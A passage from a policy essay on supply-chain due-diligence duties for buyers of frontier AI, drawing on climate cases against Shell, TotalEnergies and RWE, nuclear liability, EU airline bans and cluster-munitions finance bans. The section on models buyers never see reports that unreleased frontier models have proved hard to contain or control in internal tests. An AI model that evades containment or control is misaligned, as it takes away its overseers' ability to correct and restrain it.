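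Like AI companies, clothing factories face competition, and they cut corners because their rivals do. The usual answer is to make the same demands of everyone, which also works for AI up to a point. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue for common minimum thresholds, warning of a potential race to the bottom without them.

The comparison therefore gives little support for switching vendors, but it still gives considerable support for common requirements. Those requirements would influence a developer only to the extent that it depends on its customers. Investors, governments and the developer's own use of its models also drive the race, and a duty on buyers would not affect them.

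### Models that buyers never see

Militias make money from tantalum only if someone buys it, and the mineral passes through places where somebody can inspect it. An AI developer's most dangerous product may never be for sale, so it could cause harm without any customer buying or inspecting it.

According to Mills's report of 24 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at the companies are debating whether to use future frontier models only in-house, and some think the companies should stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous, and they disagree about whether the problem has a solution, but neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could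 slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

A developer that withholds a profitable model from release might still use it every day to write code, run experiments and design its successor. The model would then have access to the company's most sensitive systems, and no customer would ever test it. Buyers would normally credit the developer for caution, but internal use would make the withheld release less reliable evidence of it. A buyer that hears about a withheld release should therefore ask whether the developer's own staff still use the model and under what controls.

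Customers could also lose influence. A developer could keep its best model for itself and sell the model's results, such as a drug candidate or finished software. According to Mills, one idea is to offer outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. The buyer of a drug candidate might not know which model designed it, or think of itself as an AI buyer. If the internal model made the developer's research much faster, the developer would also care less if a customer threatened to leave.

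Rules can still cover models that a developer uses internally. The OECD's guidance and the laws in California and Illinois already do, and a sufficiently deep audit can examine every model a developer has.

All of this depends on someone other than the buyer. If no auditor has inspected the developer from the inside, an insurer can rely only on what the developer says. Of all the differences, this one most weakens the idea that customers can police frontier AI, and the problem would get worse if more companies stopped releasing their strongest models.

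### Which parts of the duty survive

The table sorts the parts of a supply-chain duty by how well they work for catastrophic AI risk.

| Part of the duty | Result | What it means for an AI buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy and a responsible executive | Transfers | The same as for any other supplier |
| Identifying the supplier | Transfers | Usually easier than tracing metal |
| Checking promises against conduct | Transfers | Compare frameworks, system cards and audits |
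| Publishing what the buyer asked and received | Transfers | The same questions for every developer |
| Ranking harms by severity and likelihood | Needs changing | The law makes frontier developers a priority, so buyers do not have to estimate a probability |
| Judging whether the risk is acceptable | Needs changing | Governments set the limit; until then, buyers can only object to clear failings |
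| Consulting victims and hearing complaints | Needs changing | Experts and developers' staff provide information, but cannot consent for the public |
| Corrective plans | Needs changing | Shorter deadlines, because the first failure could be the last |
| Excluding tainted goods | Needs changing | Buyers judge the whole company |
| Moving to a better supplier | Needs changing | Common requirements matter more than switching |
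| Measuring whether the harm has fallen | Fails | Years without a catastrophe reveal very little |
| Certifying one purchase as clean | Fails | The fee can pay for any of the developer's work |
| Remedy after a catastrophe | Fails | Only lesser harms are open to repair |
| Inspecting the source of the danger | Fails for buyers acting alone | Auditors or regulators need access to unreleased models |

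## How law has treated other diffuse and catastrophic harms

Lawmakers have long asked little of ordinary customers when dealing with climate change or with rare disasters that can kill many people at once, such as reactor accidents and air crashes.

| Harm | Who has the main legal duty | What an ordinary customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | States, large emitters and fuel suppliers | Pay more for fuel where the law puts a price on carbon |
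| Nuclear accidents | The operator of the plant | Nothing |
| Air crashes | Airlines and the states that certify them | Nothing, though travellers can check a list of banned airlines |
| Cluster munitions | States that have banned the weapons | Nothing, but some countries forbid banks and investors to finance the makers |

### A climate plan that never took effect

The 2024 version of the EU directive handled climate change separately from other harms. A company had to look for forced labour in its supply chain and act on what it found. For climate change, it had to adopt and carry out a "transition plan" to make its own business compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

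According to the Hague Court of Appeal's *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the plan needed targets for 2030 and for every five years until 2050, based on scientific evidence. "Where appropriate", these had to include absolute cuts in emissions from the company's own operations (scope 1), from the energy it buys (scope 2), and from the rest of its value chain, including customers' use of its products (scope 3). The company had to make its best efforts, but would not necessarily break the law by missing a target.

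This design suited a diffuse harm because each company only had to align its own conduct with a shared goal, and nobody had to trace a particular flood to a particular company. The nearest equivalent in AI is the safety framework that California makes large developers publish, but AI has no agreed goal comparable to limiting warming to 1.5°C.

Omnibus I removed the plan completely in February 2026, although the Commission and the Council had at first proposed only to simplify it, according to *CSDDD* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Noerr. Lawmakers justified the whole package mainly on grounds of cost and competitiveness. The duty had not yet applied to anyone, so there is no evidence of whether it would have cut emissions. A separate EU directive still requires large companies to report on sustainability, so the law has weakened from a duty to act towards a duty to disclose.

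The EU's emissions trading system caps the total emissions of power plants, heavy industry and European flights, and makes companies hand over allowances to cover what they emit. The Hague Court of Appeal noted that emissions covered by the system have fallen by more than 37%, though other climate policies also contributed. A newer system will make fuel suppliers buy allowances for petrol and heating fuel, and they can pass the cost on to customers. Higher prices will then give drivers a reason to use less petrol without requiring them to investigate oil companies.

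A similar system for AI would need something to count. Regulators can measure computing power, but a careful developer and a careless one may use the same amount.

### Shell's duty without a number

In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its group's emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Seven organisations and more than 17,000 individuals brought the case, according to The Hague District Court's *Royal Dutch Shell must reduce CO2 emissions*. The best-known organisation is Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth.

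The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, but agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions. It based this duty on the unwritten standard of care in Dutch law, which is what society can expect of a careful person or company. To decide what that standard required, the judges drew on the rights to life and to private and family life, and on the UN and OECD standards on responsible business, which Shell had endorsed. A court could one day use the OECD's voluntary guidance on AI in the same way.

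The judges considered how severe the danger is, how much the company contributes to it, and how much the company can do about it. Shell has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century, so they expected more of it than of most companies. They also held that the duty goes beyond obeying existing climate rules. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could have a duty that goes beyond AI legislation, if the court accepted the danger as real. The reasoning would hardly apply to an insurer that supplies 0.015% of the developer's revenue, because the insurer contributes very little to the danger and can do very little about it.

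Milieudefensie lost because the court could not determine how much Shell had to cut its emissions. The 45% figure is a global average for all sectors, and Shell's products and customers do not match the global mix. If Shell sold gas to a factory that used to burn coal, for example, its scope 3 emissions would rise while global emissions might fall. The judges also looked for a figure for oil and gas alone. Even after Milieudefensie had converted the experts' estimates to a common base year, the estimated cuts still ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas.

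The precautionary principle did not help either. It can justify action when the consequences of an activity are uncertain, but the judges pointed out that the uncertainty here was about the standard Shell had to meet, not the consequences of emissions. A court asked to tell an AI developer how much testing is enough would face both kinds of uncertainty, without even a global average to start from.

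The case is before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Clark (2026), in *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell’s duty to slash emissions*, reported that the case was billed as the first in which a country's top court would consider a company's responsibility to curb emissions. The legal guide Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. No ruling was found as of early December 2026.

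### Customers' emissions and other people's oil

Around 90% of Shell's emissions are scope 3, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Shell argued that it does not control how much petrol people burn, and that a duty to reduce these emissions would make it liable for its customers' lawful acts. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Shell's own targets for these emissions would make no sense if it had no influence over them, and that the duty would concern only Shell's own conduct.

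A French court took a similar view in June 2026, when it applied the duty of vigilance law to climate change for the first time. It gave the oil company TotalEnergies six months to report the environmental risks from customers' use of its oil and gas (Quell and Corbet, 2026, *Paris court gives French oil company TotalEnergies 6 months*). The claimants had also asked for production cuts of 37% for oil and 25% for gas by 2030, which the court did not order. The court said the law does not make companies responsible for the risks of climate change as a whole, but requires them to act "according to their own situation". Another hearing will follow in January.

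The French ruling makes it more plausible that the same law could cover catastrophic AI risk, because a court has now applied the law's broad wording to another harm with countless contributors. So far, the ruling has led to a better plan but has not reduced oil production.

Both cases concern sellers, whose equivalent in AI is a developer held responsible for what customers do with its models. An AI buyer is like the motorist, whom nobody sued. The bank ING, which Milieudefensie is suing over its climate impact, is a closer match for the buyer because a bank supplies money, as a buyer does. In August 2026 a court ruled that Milieudefensie may bring the case (Milieudefensie, *De eerste overwinning in onze Klimaatzaak tegen ING!*, 2026), but the ruling settled nothing else.

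Shell also argued that if it sold less, someone else would sell the same oil. About two-thirds of its reported scope 3 emissions come from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. Shell could obey a court order by reselling less of this fuel, which would then reach the same customers through another dealer. Shell's expert pointed to Enron, whose collapse in 2001 disturbed the oil market for only a few months before other traders took over.

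Milieudefensie's experts cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing new licences for fossil fuel extraction, the world would consume 20 to 60 fewer barrels' worth for every 100 the country did not produce. The judges did not think this helped Milieudefensie's case, because a limit on a whole country's production is very different from a limit on one company's sales. They accepted the lower court's view that any real cut in emissions is useful, but they were not convinced that this order would produce one, so the order failed on this ground as well.

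When an insurer moves its contract from one frontier developer to another, its money still goes to frontier AI, much as oil still gets sold after one trader leaves the market. A developer that delays a training run is more like a producer that leaves oil in the ground, although a rival may train a similar model.

The judges also dismissed as too speculative any signal the order might send to other investors. The same doubt applies to the hope that a buyer's choice will influence the market by example. But a court needs firmer evidence to bind one company than a parliament needs to pass a law for all of them, and a law would not leave other traders free to take over the bound company's business.

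The appeal court thought that keeping warming within the agreed limits would probably require less supply as well as less demand, and it left open the possibility that investment in new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duty of care. In April 2026 Milieudefensie sued Shell again, this time over its plans to produce more gas, according to NL Times' *New lawsuit against Shell as oil and gas giant takes step* (2026).

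### A proportional share of the cost

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house below a glacial lake in the Andes. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, because its emissions had helped to melt the glacier and raised the risk of a flood. According to Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025), he wanted RWE to pay a share of the cost of protecting his property equal to its share of global emissions. For instance, if the protection cost €4 million and RWE's share of emissions were 0.4%, it would pay €16,000.

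The first court dismissed the claim against RWE. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would exist without RWE, that everyone's emissions mix in the atmosphere, and that even a large emitter's share is too small to matter. An AI buyer could make all three arguments about its payments to a developer.

On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected that reasoning and held that a major emitter can in principle be liable for its part in climate damage, even if the damage occurs on another continent. Dehon (2025), in *Principle of Corporate Climate Responsibility for Climate Damages Established*, called this the first such decision by a higher court in Europe.

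Lliuya still lost, because he could not prove a serious and imminent danger to his house. After inspecting the site and hearing experts, the court put the chance that floodwater would reach the house within 30 years at about 1%. He cannot appeal. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) warned that the court's remarks on liability are not binding and may matter less than campaigners hope.

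Someone who sued over the risk of an AI catastrophe would have an even harder case, because experts can't study that risk the way they can study a lake and a glacier. But the court was judging the danger to one building under property law, and a 1% chance of mass death might justify action that the same chance of a flooded house does not.

Proportional shares are still a useful idea for AI, because Lliuya sought money to prevent a disaster, and compensation after an AI catastrophe may be impossible. Suppose independent testing of a frontier developer cost $100 million a year and its customers split the bill in proportion to their spending. An insurer that provided $10 million of the developer's $68 billion in revenue would pay about $14,700. Lawmakers could collect this as a levy without proving that any one customer had made the danger worse. Spending is a rougher measure of responsibility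 than tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the difference hardly matters for sums this small.

### One company answers for a reactor

Nuclear law places liability for an accident on the plant's operator instead of dividing it, an approach lawyers call "channelling". Under the two main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator is liable even if it was not careless. Victims generally cannot sue anyone else, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident.

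The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and many countries limit the total it can owe. Channelling liability to the operator spares victims from working out which of dozens of companies was at fault, and it lets insurers concentrate their cover on one party. It also persuaded suppliers to build reactors at a time when a single accident could have ruined them. Critics object that channelling protects careless suppliers and that a limit on liability amounts to a subsidy.

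Insurance covers only part of the losses from the largest accidents. At the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan did not limit the operator's liability, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion for a plant of that size. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to create a fund to keep the company in business.

Nuclear safety depends mainly on licensing. A regulator examines the design before anyone builds the plant, inspects the plant while it runs, and can shut it down. Households that buy the electricity have no duty to check any of this. They could do little with the information anyway, because the grid mixes power from many plants, much as an AI developer pools its customers' fees.

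If AI law channelled liability to developers in the same way, an ordinary insurer would not have to fear lawsuits over a model it had no part in building. But complete channelling would go too far, because a drug company that had persuaded a developer to remove a safeguard against biological misuse would escape liability for a danger it helped create.

### A list that travellers can check

In January 2004, a charter plane from the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already barred the airline for safety reasons, but the passengers had no practical way to find that out.

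A 2005 EU regulation created a common list of banned airlines. The European Commission decides which airlines go on it, with advice from national safety experts. Some bans cover every airline certified by a country, because that country's authority does not supervise them properly. Listed airlines may not fly to the EU, and travellers can check the list before booking flights elsewhere.

Ticket buyers have rights under the regulation but no duty to investigate. The seller must tell them which airline will operate the flight, and if that airline is later banned, they can get a refund or take another flight. An AI buyer would benefit from similar rights to know which developer made the model and to leave the contract without penalty if a regulator finds the developer unsafe.

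A list of unsafe AI developers would be harder to create. Aviation authorities can apply international standards based on decades of accident investigations, and their inspectors can recognise a badly maintained aircraft. Most of the banned airlines also matter little to European travellers, whereas banning one of the few frontier developers would disrupt thousands of businesses.

A government could abuse such a list too, as the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Any official list of AI developers would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

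### Refusing to finance the maker

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. A 2008 treaty bans the weapons for its member countries and forbids those countries to help anyone make them. Some members interpret this as a ban on investing in the manufacturers, and several have passed laws prohibiting such investment. Belgium had already banned such financing in 2007.

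These bans generally depend on what the company makes, not on what the money is for. A bank that gives a manufacturer a general loan cannot defend itself by saying that the loan paid for truck parts, because that frees other money for bombs. Belgium allows finance for a separate project if the company declares in writing that none of it will go to the weapons, but this finance can still free the company's other money for them.

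It is hard to tell how much the bans achieved. The American manufacturer Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, but it cited falling orders and difficulty getting export approval. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and Lithuania left it in 2025. Investors' refusal to invest may have added pressure on some companies, but it did not end production where governments still wanted the weapons.

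Excluding a supplier means a buyer need not argue about whether its own payment contributed to harm. But exclusion needs a clear criterion, and legislators had one here because they had decided that nobody should make the product at all. Few governments think that about frontier AI, though they could still exclude developers for specific conduct, such as refusing an independent audit or failing to report stolen weights. An insurer would then not have to consider whether its 0.015% share mattered, because it could not buy from that developer until the developer corrected the problem.

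### Whether this is the state's job

The record of these other fields supports the view that governments should protect people from catastrophe, and that duties on buyers are a poor substitute. Governments license reactors, certify airlines and cap emissions. They can inspect a company whether or not it sells anything, bind all its competitors to the same rules, and set a limit on risk with more authority than an insurer's board.

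Dutch courts have likewise found it easier to hold the state to a target than to hold a company to one. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld an order for the government to cut national emissions by 25% by the end of 2020. In November 2026, in a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire, an appeal court refused to suspend the government's duty to draft binding national targets, according to *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling* (Gore-Langton, 2026). In the Shell case, the judges said measures against climate change are primarily up to legislators and governments.

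The usual reply is that buyers matter most where the state has not acted. The same judges held that companies like Shell have a duty even where no public rule requires them to act. But they limited that duty to companies that contribute significantly to the problem and have the power to help solve it, which leaves out most buyers.

The reply is also incomplete, because a legal duty on buyers is itself an act of the state. A parliament that can make 2,907 companies question five developers could regulate the developers directly, which would probably achieve more for less money. A duty on buyers is not necessarily faster either, since the EU directive will not apply until five years after its adoption.

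The case for a duty on buyers is much stronger in a country with no frontier developers. Its government can set conditions for models sold there, but it has little means of inspecting a laboratory in California or a model that the laboratory uses only in-house. It can, however, regulate the domestic banks, insurers and hospitals that pay the laboratory. Supply-chain laws began with the same problem. A duty on buyers may also be useful where the government is itself a customer that wants fewer safeguards, although private buyers will seldom match its influence.

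The danger remains that lawmakers will pass the weaker law and consider the matter settled. The European Union holds that due diligence complements specific rules, such as those on product safety, and does not replace them. A law on AI buyers could apply this principle by requiring less of buyers as public oversight grew. Until a regulator had examined the developers, large buyers would have to ask the full set of questions. After that, they would only have to check that their developer had a valid licence. If the regulator stopped inspecting, the full duty would return.
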